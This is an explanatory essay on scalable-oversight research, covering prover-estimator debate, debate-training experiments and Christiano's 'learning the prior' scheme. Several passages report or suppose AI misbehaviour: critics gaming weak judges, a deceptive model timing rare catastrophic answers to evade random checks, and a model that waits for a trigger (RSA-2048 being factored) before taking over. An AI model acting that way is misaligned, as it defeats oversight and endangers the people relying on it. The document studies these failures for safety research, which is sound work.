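One proposed remedy was to let the opponent set a test. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors of the product. The opponent knows the answer, so it can expose a debater that falsely claims it can solve such problems. But the test question has to look just like the questions in the debate, and for some problems making one up is as hard as solving a real one. A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that nobody knew how to formalise when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against the debater, but that a protocol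 with better properties was on its way.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

In that protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the two debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The version revised in July 2026 works as follows.

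1. **Opening.** Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. **Challenge.** Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. **Splitting.** Alice offers a fixed number of subclaims, q. A rule known to everyone determines whether the claim is true from which subclaims are true.
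4. **Estimates.** Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, so he can express beliefs such as "exactly one of these is false".
5. **Scoring.** The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's reward is the result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim, multiplied by +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of her reward.
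6. **Next claim.** Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
7. **Last round.** When the claim is simple enough, human judgement replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so that she can't adapt it to what has happened so far.

For example, say Bob gave a claim 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply that it is 60% likely. On average, Alice gains 0.3 if she said "too high" and loses 0.3 if she said "too low". Rewards also grow by a constant factor each round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late than he could have gained earlier.

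The argument for a false statement F from the previous section shows how this helps against obfuscation. Alice defends F with two claims, A and "if A, then F", exactly one of which is false. Bob no longer has to guess which. He can give F a probability of 0 and each claim a 50% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent because the argument fails whichever claim is false. Alice then has to pick a claim that Bob put at 50% and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, which she can do no better than chance.

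An honest Alice is in a better position. If Bob gives her true answer a low probability, he must either keep defending that error until a person checks the last claim or switch to accurate estimates at an earlier subclaim, which makes his estimates inconsistent. At each step, Alice picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth, and she is rewarded when the error is exposed.

### The theorem and the stability condition

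The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels of splitting, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable to degree ρ, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. In the other direction, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

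P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. An Alice who is right 70% of the time therefore earns at most about 70% of what honesty would guarantee. This half does not need stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still does not reward false ones on average.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims produce only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

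Suppose eight out of 12 studies found a drug effective. The claim that most of the studies found it effective is wrong only if at least two of those eight are wrong. In the worst case the errors always come in pairs, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong, and ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps fails if any step is wrong. In the worst case the errors never occur together, so a 1% chance of error in each step gives a 12% chance that the proof fails. Here ρ is 12, the highest value that 12 subclaims can produce.

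The theorem still covers the proof, but its guarantee is weak because training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal. The earlier debates about primes halve a chain of a million steps 20 times, and each halving gives two subclaims that must both be true. Then ρ is 2 and d is 20, so training needs about a million debates, which saves nothing over checking every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests sending mathematical subclaims to the proof checker Lean and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

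Adding evidence makes an argument more stable but also makes Bob's task harder, because he has to consider every combination of subclaims. The bound on the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and almost 69 billion for 12. Small groups of subclaims are more promising. If a claim has three true subclaims and any two are enough to support it, ρ is 1.5 and the factor is 512.

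Another result is that if Alice settled on a strategy first and Bob then found his best reply, training with an error parameter of 1% would converge to Alice answering more than 95% of questions correctly. But if ρ is 4 and there are three levels, each of the two conditions on her arguments has to hold for all but about one in 25,600 questions. The guarantee is about averages, so it doesn't ensure that a judge can identify the right answer in any particular debate.

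The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computation. The theorem establishes that a fairly small Bob exists. Whether ordinary training would find him is a separate question. (The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it.)

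Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. A reader commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other researchers, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or very similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against.

### Beliefs held only on their record

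Bob's estimates can be pure intuition. He may give a claim a 30% probability because similar claims have usually turned out to be false, and the rules don't require him to explain. *Avoiding Obfuscation* compares him to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and asks for more tests there. This improves on the older protocols, in which an honest debater with a well-founded suspicion but no specific objection would lose.

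But an estimate cannot replace Alice's argument. Suppose she believes a claim only because the pattern behind it has worked before, and Bob gives it a 10% probability. To show that he is wrong, she needs subclaims that eventually lead to something a person can check. If there are none, Bob can stay at 10% without losing points. A developer can't just accept Bob's probability as the answer either. The scoring rewards him for being consistent and for agreeing with human judgement at the end, so when no human judgement bears on the question, his probability need not reflect what he has learned.

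Alice can sometimes argue from a method's track record. "Energy conservation gave the right answer more often than adding up forces" is a claim about a majority of past problems, much like the claim about drug studies, and it could be stable for the same reason. But a trained model has no record of how often each method worked, and even if it did, the judge would still have to decide whether past success carries over to the new problem. Alice must also be able to name the method, and many intuitions combine thousands of learned habits, with no single rule whose successes could be counted.

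### Barnes's criticism and the reply

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The original problem was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which takes more than avoiding being fooled. Barnes said the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original report. She also read the 2025 stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. The 2026 definition allows some accumulation, but this can make training take as much work as checking everything, as the example of the million-step chain shows.

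Irving answered, "I agree with this!" The summary had already said that the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving could prove that a stable version exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but a judge might not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might rarely arise in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know has a compact, stable argument. She thought there were easy counterexamples to the idea that most knowledge has such an argument, such as a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translations, but that they might be rare. The second hope was that someone might devise a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were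 one. She added that even this would not reach everything a model knows, because some of it may have no argument that people can understand.

Jacob Pfau, also of AISI, was more optimistic. He expected language models to keep generalising usefully from questions with checkable answers to ones that are harder to check, so for him the practical issue was how many resources it would take to make that generalisation more reliable through debate.

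AISI's plans at the time included more experiments with human participants and datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments. Irving thought most experiments since the original one had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and researchers to ask whether judges reached the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate beat a baseline by a significant margin. AISI also offered grants of up to £200,000 for outside work.

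The agenda also covered mistakes people make consistently. One reader imagined judges who always find positive-sounding claims more probable, which Alice could exploit by choosing her wording. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem, since such a bias could spoil the result even if people checked every branch of an argument. He was especially worried about automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

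### Training models to debate

Most experiments have used simpler games than the theory describes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made judges more accurate, which earlier training had not done to a significant degree. The 2026 experiments mostly let the model choose its own answer and measure whether that answer improves, because the answer is what developers would use after training.

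Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems from a set of competition mathematics questions, and described the work in a July research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. One copy of the model proposed a solution and another criticised it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged the proposal. A longer version of the debate added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the known correct answers. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

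Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate ended with accuracy between that of the proposer with no critic and that of the one trained on correct answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because this judge was almost perfect from the start. In the longer debate, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct and attacked it only in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Accuracy may have kept rising despite this because training compares several attempts at the same question, so a correct solution benefits even if the judge rejects it only slightly less often than a wrong one.

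Wells and colleagues describe these results as signs of life. The curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer with no critic.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published the following month, reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind with a stronger model and harder problems, similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model that solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The best accuracy on new problems was as follows.

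| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with a critic kept the model's accuracy near its peak, whereas without one the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This matters more than the difference of two percentage points. On questions with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so a method that maintains accuracy is much safer. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate made up for this.

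These benefits depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Even with the limit, the DeepMind team found the critic demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. The team does not mind exaggeration as long as the first answer improves, but acknowledges that a word limit may also keep out serious objections.

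It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which involved no training, found no benefit from rebuttals. Gould and colleagues leave open whether a trained critic would be more useful if the proposer were optimized more strongly.

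Only Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate itself. Their models had one to eight billion parameters and debated questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this more to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training than to scale. That is hard to establish because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates were shallow and the feedback was unreliable. They also trained the estimator directly on another model's verdict about each subclaim, although the theory does not assume that such verdicts are available. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to implement, but it did not test obfuscated arguments.

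All these tasks have answers that researchers can check, and most can be argued step by step. They test whether an opponent makes a judge harder to exploit, but give little evidence about beliefs that rest on experience. Pfau proposed a test that comes closer to covering such beliefs. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to explain why the real proof is more natural. That judgment depends on mathematical taste, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for it would look like.

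## The view that the assessor should be given what the data teach

Debaters who rely on experience can't review all their training data each time an opponent doubts them. Barnes suggested to Filan that a developer could instead go through the data once and keep the result in a form people can consult. Later debates could then end either in a step of reasoning or in a recorded lesson, such as the kinds of mechanics problem for which energy arguments usually give the right answer.

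Learning the prior is a proposal for making such a record. The record, which Christiano calls Z, contains the facts, rules and estimates that the assessor takes as given when predicting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the goal as training AI to generalise from data as a person would, rather than training it directly on a human label for every item. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version under the name used in the title, *Imitative Generalisation*, and called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

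### Why a network's own prior may be unsafe

A prior is the plausibility a learner assigns to each hypothesis before it sees any data. Many hypotheses fit the same data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. A neural network's prior comes implicitly from details of the training method, which may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one the training algorithm reaches most easily, or the one that still works when random parts are switched off. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, objects that none of these comes close to what a person would believe after studying the same data. The network therefore needs more data than it should, and it may generalise in ways people would reject.

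In a companion essay, Christiano gave two reasons to treat this as a safety problem. The first is inaccessible information. A network's prior may work well for the questions that an agent with simple goals needs to answer but badly for the questions people care about. The second is that training may find a better prior than its own and produce a model that uses that prior to make inferences.

To explain the second reason, Christiano uses universal priors, which give some weight to every computable way of predicting. With enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions, but with limited data their conclusions can differ a great deal. For example, a prior might favour short programs but use a wasteful programming language, in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. If the best explanation of some data takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language, it takes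 10,000 in the wasteful one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language takes 2,000 wasteful characters, a program consisting of the interpreter and the explanation takes only 3,000, so the prior will favour this indirect route.

Christiano thinks that an intelligent agent could play the same role as the interpreter. Before seeing any data, an agent could rule out most hypotheses by asking which ones explain why it exists and make its choices matter. It would then predict better than the prior that produced it. But many different goals give an agent a reason to predict well for now, so training might select an agent that stops predicting well once nobody can check its predictions. Christiano is unsure how serious either problem is in practice. He would prefer to give the system a prior so good that no agent inside it could predict better. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised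 both essays, thought this might be unnecessary because methods for dealing with hidden goals could also remove the danger from a bad prior.

### From human forecasts to the full scheme

Suppose a developer has a dataset D of questions x with known answers y, such as forecasting questions from the last few years, and wants answers to a new set D*, such as questions about the coming years. Normally the developer would train a network on D, apply it to D*, and hope that the network generalizes. Christiano builds up the alternative from two simpler cases.

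In the simplest case, both sets are small and human-level forecasts are good enough. The developer can do without machine learning and hire someone to read all of D, learn what they can from it and then forecast every question in D*.

Now suppose that D* is too large for people to work through, but D is still small enough to study. The developer pays people to forecast a random sample of questions from D*, trains a model to predict their forecasts, and uses it for the remaining questions. The people apply lessons from the past to the future, so the model only has to predict what they would have said about more questions of the same kind.

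The hard case is when D contains billions of examples and people have time to read only a few pages. The full scheme searches for the few pages that would help them most. Z might contain some forecasting methods, a few important assumptions about the world and estimates of many quantities. People do two things with any proposed Z. They judge how plausible it is on its face, which gives Prior(Z). They also take it on trust and say how probable each answer would then be, which gives the likelihood. A model f learns to predict these probabilities, and the search looks for the Z that maximises

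log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every question and known answer in D. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so they are never above zero, and a total closer to zero is better.

Shah gave an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. D is the number of new cases on each of the last 14 days, D* is the number on each of the next 14, and Z might be a formula in which cases grow exponentially from 17 February. To score the formula, a person looks at one past day at a time and says how probable the recorded number would be if the formula were right. They also judge whether exponential growth is believable. A computer adds up the results, and the person never has to consider the whole dataset at once.

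### What each model imitates

*Imitative Generalisation* divides the learning among three models.

| Model | What it imitates | Where its training data come from | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior model | How plausible a person finds Z | People judge the versions of Z that the search is considering | Throughout the search |
| Likelihood model for D | How probable a person finds answer y to question x, if Z is true | People judge questions and answers from D, using the current Z | Throughout the search |
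| Answering model for D* | The same judgement about new questions | People answer a random sample from D*, using the final Z | After the search |

The models would probably share most of their weights. In Christiano's version, f serves as both the likelihood model and the answering model, and is trained on questions from D and D* together while the search is still running. When a reader described a model trained on D and then run on D*, Christiano replied that the developer should never do this and has no need to.

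People find it hard to put a number on the plausibility of several pages of text, so Barnes would show them two versions of Z and ask which is more believable. The prior model can learn a score from many such comparisons. The search also needs only comparisons, because it just has to pick the version that does better overall.

The prior and likelihood models have to keep learning because the search keeps changing Z. They are first trained on human judgements of early versions of Z, and may be wrong about later versions that look quite different. A search for high scores will tend to find versions that the models overrate. Fresh human judgements correct these errors, and the models need to be accurate only near the current Z.

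None of the three models learns from the true answers in D. If a misleading Z would lead a person to give the correct answer a probability of 30%, the likelihood model should also output 30%, even though 90% would be a better prediction. The true answers affect only the choice of Z. One reader of *Learning the prior* worried that f, which might be far larger than Z, would store facts about the data and make Z irrelevant. Christiano answered that storing such facts would not reduce f's loss, which depends on what the person would say. A fact can improve the predictions only if it is in Z, where the person can use it.

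Finding a good Z may be the hardest part, and it could be much harder than training a network directly on D. The task of f is also harder than an ordinary predictor's, because f must respond correctly to whatever Z contains. Christiano suggests asking people to propose versions of Z, or small changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate their proposals. He was fairly optimistic about solving such engineering problems unless they turn out to be impossible. Barnes was more cautious. In 2021 she told Filan that she knew of impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing, but none that seemed likely to work in practice. Researchers have since optimised written prompts for language models, and a reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) noticed "big similarities to imitative generalization".

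### Huskies and snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but not the names of the breeds, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, but some in D* are on grass. A network trained on D may learn that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, because that rule works as well on D as any description of the animal. It will then misidentify the huskies on grass.

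Here Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photographs. One version defines a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another defines it as any dog with snow below it. Suppose people label D equally well with either version, but find the snow rule a much stranger definition of a breed. The following numbers are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Instruction | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
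|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −20 | −100 | −120 |
| Has snow below | −45 | −100 | −145 |

The wolf description scores 25 higher, so people would consider it about 72 billion times more probable after seeing the data. They then use that description to label a sample of photographs from D*, including huskies on grass, and the answering model learns to imitate their labels.

The prior doesn't always decide the outcome. In some photographs the dog may be too far away to make out its coat, while the snow is obvious. If the snow rule fits D better by 30, its log-likelihood is −70 and its total is −115, so it beats the wolf description by 5. Making the correct label twice as probable in about 43 photographs would be enough to give the snow rule that advantage of 30.

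| Instruction | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −20 | −100 | −120 |
| Has snow below | −45 | −70 | −115 |

More data of the same kind would make this worse, because the difference in fit grows with every photograph while the difference in priors stays at 25. More varied data would help. Suppose D also contained two huskies on grass, and people gave the label "husky" a 1% probability for each under the snow rule and 90% under the wolf description. The snow rule would lose about 9 points and the wolf description only 0.2, so the wolf description would be ahead again. A longer Z could also include both the fact that huskies look like wolves and the fact that whoever took these photographs liked snow. People could then use both clues on D and drop the second when the photographs came from somewhere else.

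The scheme is for cases where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. It isn't needed for recognising huskies because, as *Imitative Generalisation* points out, a developer could buy a guide to dog breeds or let the labellers study D and make their own notes. The scheme also assumes that models can learn to imitate human judgements accurately. If they can't, the models' limitations will also affect the results.

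### The match with Bayesian updating

The objective is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the answers in D are independent of one another once Z is given, the probability of Z after seeing them is

P(Z | D) = Prior(Z) × Π P(y | x, Z) / P(D),

where Π means multiplying together the likelihoods of all the answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and P(D) can be left out because it is the same for every Z. What remains is the quantity that the search maximises. The best Z is therefore the one that a person would think most probable if they could read all of D and update on it correctly.

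One reader asked Barnes why a developer shouldn't just ask people for that final judgement. Barnes replied that people can't form it because they can't read all the data. They can supply the prior and the likelihoods in small pieces, and machine learning can do the part that requires going through all the data.

Choosing the single most probable Z discards information about uncertainty. If the snow rule and the wolf description were the only two hypotheses, the snow rule's narrow win would give it a probability of about 99.3% and leave the wolf description with 0.7%. Christiano wants Z to keep such information. For example, Z could give a range of 2 to 3 for the number of people each patient infects, with every value equally likely. Barnes also told Filan that she did not mean Z to be a single best guess.

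If Z is a whole distribution over hypotheses, a penalty takes the place of the prior term. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The search then maximises the average log-likelihood of the data under the hypotheses in Z, minus the KL divergence of Z from the prior. This total equals

log P(D) − KL(Z ‖ posterior),

where the posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best Z is exactly the posterior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a detailed reconstruction of the idea, nevertheless concludes that every concrete version so far seems to produce only a single most probable Z.

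### Same-distribution prediction

Machine learning is most reliable in same-distribution prediction, where new cases are drawn at random from the same pool as the training cases. The scheme tries to use it only in this way. The prior model scores versions of Z similar to ones that people have just judged, and the likelihood model scores questions from D similar to ones that people have just answered. People take the risky step from D to D*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes splitting D* at random, so that people answer one part with the help of Z and the answering model handles the rest.

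One reader asked whether this merely moved the problem, since a network with an odd prior would still be predicting what people say. Christiano replied that the developer can draw as many samples from D* as they like, and that networks do well under those conditions. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some questions after learning from the same human answers, so the results can't depend on human beliefs alone. Christiano had meant only that human beliefs determine how the lessons of D apply to D*. He also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still misclassify pictures altered to fool it, as existing classifiers do.

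Random checks can establish how good the answers are on average. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious failures, the developer can be 95% confident that serious failures occur less than about 0.03% of the time. But that rate would still allow up to about 300 serious failures in a million answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Learning the prior*, described how a model could exploit this deliberately. The model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell which questions are for training, so it gives a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N), or 1 in 100,000 if N is 10,000. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that a deceptive model could survive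 training this way.

Christiano accepted the objection too. The scheme limits only average failure, and developers need another method for failures too rare to appear in training. He still thought it was progress, because without Z people wouldn't know enough to recognise a bad answer, so they couldn't make the model behave well even on average. Z gives them a standard to compare its answers with, which leaves the ordinary problem of making a model reliable.

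That problem is still difficult. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models now have so many users that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. To estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer samples, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shifted their sampling towards partly written responses that seemed more likely to end in failure. Such methods suit failures whose probability varies gradually from one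 input to another, but a model that behaves perfectly until it receives a particular signal might provide nothing to extrapolate from.

Developers can also search for failures and train the model to avoid them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why this adversarial training can miss catastrophic behaviour. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, or put more resources than the testers did into finding harmful ones. A capable model may also avoid acting catastrophically when it detects signs that it is in training. Christiano illustrates the difficulty by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twentieth would then take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, while situations that no tester thought of would keep arising outside testing.

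A random split can't hide everything that changes between training and use, either. Shah imagined a model that predicts COVID cases from the formula in Z until someone factors RSA-2048. All its answers up to then would pass inspection. Once the number is factored, the model can be fairly sure that its training is over, so it predicts a billion cases and takes over the world while everyone is hiding at home.

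Hubinger thought the scheme's main advantage was that people with access to Z could check any answer, even after release, and that a model couldn't prepare for random checks. Shah replied that developers already do much the same when they test a model on data held back from training, and that a model might predict which answers they would check. The two agreed that, for safety, the answers people check must come from the same pool as the answers they use. The main benefit of also training on that pool is more accurate answers.

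Random checks during use would probably reveal a model that had begun to give bad answers often, but they might come too late if a single answer could do great damage. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds no strong argument that the scheme prevents a model from having hidden goals. The training rewards a model for answering as people would, and a model with the goal of gaining power could answer that way for as long as it served that goal. Another reader of *Learning the prior* doubted that a trustworthy prior could be learned from an untrustworthy one, since an agent that controlled the original network's predictions would also have a reason to influence the learned prior. Christiano regards hidden goals as separate from the problem he set out to solve.

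### When the background material is too long to read

People given a few pages of notes would not forecast as well as a network trained on billions of examples. Christiano points out that they wouldn't even match someone who had spent years practising on D. For them to match the network, Z may have to be as large as a library, and nobody could read all of it before answering a question.

Debate or amplification could help people use such a Z. For the likelihood, two models would debate what to predict about x if everything in Z were true, quoting only the relevant passages. An assessor labelling a photograph of a husky would see only the entries on similar breeds. For the prior, one debater could point to a passage that makes Z less believable and the other could defend it. With amplification, copies of a model would look up parts of Z and report back. With either method, f would learn to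 predict the judgement people reach with this help, and would still not learn from the true answers in D.

Barnes expects the combination to answer questions that debate alone could not feasibly answer. Learning the prior requires many passes through the data during the search for Z, but later debates can refer to Z instead.

One reader asked why amplification couldn't work directly from D, if it can handle a very large Z. Christiano answered that this would leave open how people and their assistants should learn from D, and that they would have to do so at least as well as ordinary machine learning does. The reader added that Z would have a clear advantage if it were much smaller than D, because the data would have to be condensed only once. The models that assist people also have to train on questions from both D and D*, or the developer would again be relying on a network to generalize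 from old questions to new ones.

Used in this way, debate has to lead to correct answers and also produce sensible judgements about how plausible a huge body of claims is. Obfuscated arguments could affect these judgements too. Christiano later moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than the network itself, partly because of such concerns.

### Whether plausible explanations would do as well

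A reader of *Imitative Generalisation* asked whether its method was any different from simply training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with rewards for correct predictions and penalties for explanations that sound fishy.

Barnes replied that nothing in this method would tie the explanation to the reasoning the model actually used. A network could identify huskies by the snow, write that it had recognised a dog like a wolf, and earn the full reward on D for both its label and its explanation. People reading the explanation would have no warning that the network would mislabel huskies on grass.

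In learning the prior, people make predictions from Z, and Z's score depends partly on how accurate those predictions are. Suppose there are 50 breeds and the descriptions in Z are pleasant but useless. A labeller who can only guess gives each correct label a probability of 2%, which adds −3.9 to the log-likelihood per photograph, or −391 over 100 photographs. If useful descriptions let people give the correct labels a probability of 80%, the total is only −22. The useless Z would have to be enormously more plausible than the useful one to make up the difference. People use the same Z to label D*, so its description of huskies determines how they label a husky on grass.

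The scheme can still go wrong if Z is an instruction to rely on something people don't understand. Barnes gave Filan the example of a Z that consists of an instruction to copy the output of a particular large neural network. People who followed it would get the answers in D right but would not know whether to trust the network on D*. A more informative Z would score higher only if people considered this one implausible enough. Barnes hoped that if the network contained any further structure that people could understand, a Z that explained this structure would score higher than the instruction to copy. But if the network captures even slightly more of the data than people can with the best readable account, its advantage grows with every example, and on a large enough dataset that advantage will outweigh any fixed penalty, as the snow rule's did.

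## What form the background material could take and how to judge it

Z needs a form that people can understand. To compete with the instruction to copy a neural network, that form must also be able to hold almost everything a network learns, and a computer must be able to search it nearly as easily as it trains a network. Barnes told Filan that finding such a form seemed to be the core of the problem. Researchers have considered four candidates.

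| Form of Z | What it can hold | How a developer would search for it | How a person would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pages of text | A few rules, assumptions and estimates | People propose changes, and a model learns to propose more | Read all of it before predicting |
| A library of text | Far more facts and rules, if words can express them | The same way, but among vastly more possible texts | Judge a debate in which models quote the relevant passages |
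| Text that another model produces piece by piece | Text too long for anyone to write out | Adjust a short list of numbers that controls what the model writes | Ask the model for one piece at a time |
| A neural network with written annotations | Anything a network can learn, including patterns that are hard to put into words | Adjust the weights and the annotations together | Run the network and read what its labelled parts have detected |

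### Why text may not be enough

*Imitative Generalisation* points out that explaining in words how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. People working from a written list of features may also do worse than people who have learned what each breed looks like. Diagrams would help because people are good at vision, but they aren't comparably good at working out how proteins fold. Barnes told Filan that a text containing everything AlphaFold knows would be horribly inefficient to search for, and that its readers would have no idea what was going on.

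Text is also awkward to search over. When a network trains, the algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights at once in the direction that helps. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a search over text has to try replacing whole words or passages and check the effect on the score.

When Christiano first proposed learning the prior, he thought text could in principle express any Z, provided that debate or amplification worked at all. But the text might be many times larger than the network it had to compete with, so he suggested using a second model in place of text too long to write out. If Z were trillions of words long, the model could output the i-th word on request.

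Christiano doubted that a plain sequence of words would work, and preferred a tree. The model would explain a complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, then explain each of those in simpler terms still, until it reached something a person could read. If every object had ten parts, 12 levels would give a trillion pieces at the lowest level, but the model would only have to explain one object at a time.

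A search could explore versions of such a Z by adjusting a short list of numbers that determines which version the model describes. Before the search, the model would learn to imitate the versions that people come up with when other models help them. People could not interpret the numbers themselves, so they could read Z only by asking the model about it.

New questions might depend on pieces of Z that no question in D needed, so the data would not have tested those pieces. Christiano told a reader that judging the prior should prevent this. A model arguing that Z is needlessly complicated benefits from examining any piece that the questions in D don't use, so every piece should come up somewhere during training.

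### A network with labels on its parts

Z could instead be a neural network together with notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, and another that the last neuron indicates whether the dog is a husky. People would judge whether the network and its notes make sense together, then label photographs assuming the notes are correct. The search could start from a network already trained on D, so it would have parts that detect useful features.

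*Imitative Generalisation* explains the advantage by imagining that the person labelling the photographs is blind. A written Z would have to take them through each photograph pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges and other simple features. The text would be enormous and the work impractically slow. An annotated network does those calculations itself, and its labels show that a photograph contains, for example, pointy ears, a fluffy coat and a tail. The labeller can then work out that the dog is a husky and answer other questions about the picture. The parts of the network that find these features can stay black boxes as long as their labels are right, just as sighted people can recognise ears without knowing how their brains do it.

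Testing whether a label helps people answer correctly on D catches many mistakes. Barnes gave Filan the example of a part labelled as a detector of pointy ears that actually detects boats. Anyone who relied on that label would get the dogs wrong, so Z would score badly. But if a part that detects snow is labelled "husky", people will still answer correctly throughout D, because every husky there is standing on snow. Only the prior can expose this mistake. Someone who follows the connections will see that the supposed husky detector receives no input from the parts for ears, tails and coats, and can reject the label as implausible.

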